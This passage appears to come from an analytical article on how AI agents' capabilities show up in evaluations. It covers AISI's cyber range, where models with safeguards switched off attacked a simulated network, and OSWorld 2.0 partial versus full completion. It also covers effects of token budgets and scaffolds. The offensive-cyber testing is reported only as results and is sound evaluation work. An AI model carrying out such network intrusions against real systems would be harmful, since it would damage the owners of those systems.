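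GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Another GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. A model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed in 11 out of 11 runs only about one time in 20, so GPT-6 Astra's true rate is probably higher.

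A gating step would produce a jump from none to all between one model and the next, but so would some other causes. AISI attributes the success to stronger problem-solving of a kind its earlier networks had not required. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models as forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. Those skills probably help at many points in the task. As the earlier arithmetic on steepness showed, a task of many equally hard steps can also fall quite suddenly.

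It is also hard to say which step stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. A network with no planted route has no predefined list of steps, and different runs may take different paths.

After completion reached 100%, solutions kept getting faster and cheaper. Help Net Security reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra on the same task. If ability had been rising just as steadily before the first success, a yes-or-no score would not have shown it.

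The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. An error in the network's setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error would not explain why it failed.

### Why the average rises smoothly

A single task can go from never finished to always finished while the average completion rate over many tasks climbs steadily. Suppose 100 tasks each have one gating step, and an agent finishes a task once its ability exceeds the difficulty of that step. Each task then jumps from 0% to 100% completion, which adds only one percentage point to the average. If the gating steps differ in difficulty, the jumps come at different times, and the average at ability x is F(x), the share of gating steps with difficulty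 below x.

The effect is strong even if each step takes some time to learn. If the success curve for a gating step has steepness a, success on that step goes from 10% to 90% over a gain in ability of 4.4/a. If the difficulties of the 100 gating steps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5/a, the average goes from 10% to 90% over about 13.6/a. Someone who judged each task by the average would therefore overestimate the gain in ability it needs by a factor of about three.

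Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its general capability. Some of the curves are steep and others shallow. A shallow curve could mean that models improve gradually on each task, or that they go abruptly from failing to solving each task, but at very different levels of capability for different tasks. METR's time horizon also averages over tasks, so it has the same ambiguity.

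McFadyen and colleagues used repeated attempts at each task to split the gains of successive models into *reach*, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, and *reliability*, the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks. They could do this for six benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Newer models had greater reach on all six and greater reliability on all but the medical one.

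Many tasks went through a period when models solved them on only some attempts, since later models became more reliable on tasks that earlier ones could already solve. If every task had gone from unsolved to almost always solved between one model and the next, later models would have had little reliability left to gain. In cybersecurity, mathematics and terminal work, the gains were larger on the harder tasks.

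This seems to conflict with the repeated runs of coding agents, where most agents either always or never fixed a given bug. Both can be true if the period when agents succeed only some of the time is short for most tasks and longer for hard ones. The results for The Last Ones fit this, since the share of attempts that finished it rose from zero to about two thirds over several models.

### Half the credit, a fifth of the tasks

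XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) shows a clear gap between making progress on a task and completing it. It has 108 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim using evidence from emails, bank records and an old report, and a new email may change the requirements while it works. A grader checks an average of 27 points per task in the final state of the computer, in no fixed order.

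Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the June release, finished 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so its unfinished runs averaged 43% of the available credit.

That figure doesn't fit two simple explanations. If a single hard step near the end were the usual obstacle, unfinished runs would have scored close to 100%. If the 27 checks were independent and equally hard, an agent that passed 55% of them would finish about one task in ten million, and an agent that finished 20.6% of tasks would have a partial score of about 94%. Opus 4.8 passed nearly everything on some tasks and lost much of the credit on others, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks or runs.

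XLANG Lab concludes that agents lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask the user, and skip the final check. Recovery and repair made up less than 7% of the agents' activity. These weaknesses can appear at any point in a task, and a single one, such as not checking the result, could make an agent lose different marks on every task.

Models also finished longer tasks less often. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison finished any that take more than 163 minutes. XLANG Lab notes that partial scores stayed high even on the longest tasks.

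Models with similar partial scores can differ in how often they finish tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% and finished 13.0% of tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 scored 48.9% and finished 18.2%. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported that Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, finished 21.2% of tasks with a partial score of 53.3%, close to the results of Opus 4.8.

### Steps that fall without a new model

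An agent may get past a hard step with no change to the model, because the evaluator gives it more tokens. Suppose each attempt at a step uses a million tokens and succeeds 2% of the time, and the agent notices every failure and tries again. It passes the step 18% of the time with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 87% of the time with 100 million.

McFadyen and colleagues raised budgets well above those evaluators usually allow and averaged the gains over six models.

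| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (terminal tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

More tokens brought large gains where the usual budget was small, though the gains varied a good deal between models. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. More tokens changed little on the software tests, where the usual budgets were already generous, so the agents there probably weren't failing for lack of tries. GPT-5.5 likewise finished about 14% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 turns.

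The scaffold also limits how far an agent can get. A model can read only a certain amount of text at once, and without help a long run ends when it reaches that limit, so the success rate on any later step is zero. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold let a run continue by replacing its earlier part with a summary the model wrote.

It also let the agent submit an answer more than once. Between the first submission and the last, success rose by 6 points on the mathematics problems and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, the gain was 9 points without feedback and 25 when the agent was told whether each answer was right. Few real tasks provide such feedback, so part of that improvement would disappear outside a test.

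In OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab let some models take several actions per turn instead of one. Opus 4.7 then finished 18.2% of the tasks instead of 13.9%, while its partial score stayed at about 49%. Opus 4.8 improved on both measures. Opus 4.7's gain is only about five tasks and could be due to chance. If the gain is real, a small change to the scaffold turned partial work into finished work without improving its average quality.

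Developers also keep training a model after they announce it. A newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same name as the one AISI tested in April, finished twice as many runs of The Last Ones and also finished Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that notable jumps don't always require a new release. Anyone who dates the fall of a hard step by a model's release could therefore miss it.

Evaluators can remove a step by accident. Because of the setup error in Zero Energy, the models didn't first have to break into the machines on the edge of the network. Mathur reports that AISI will fix the error and test the next version from starting positions both outside and inside the network.
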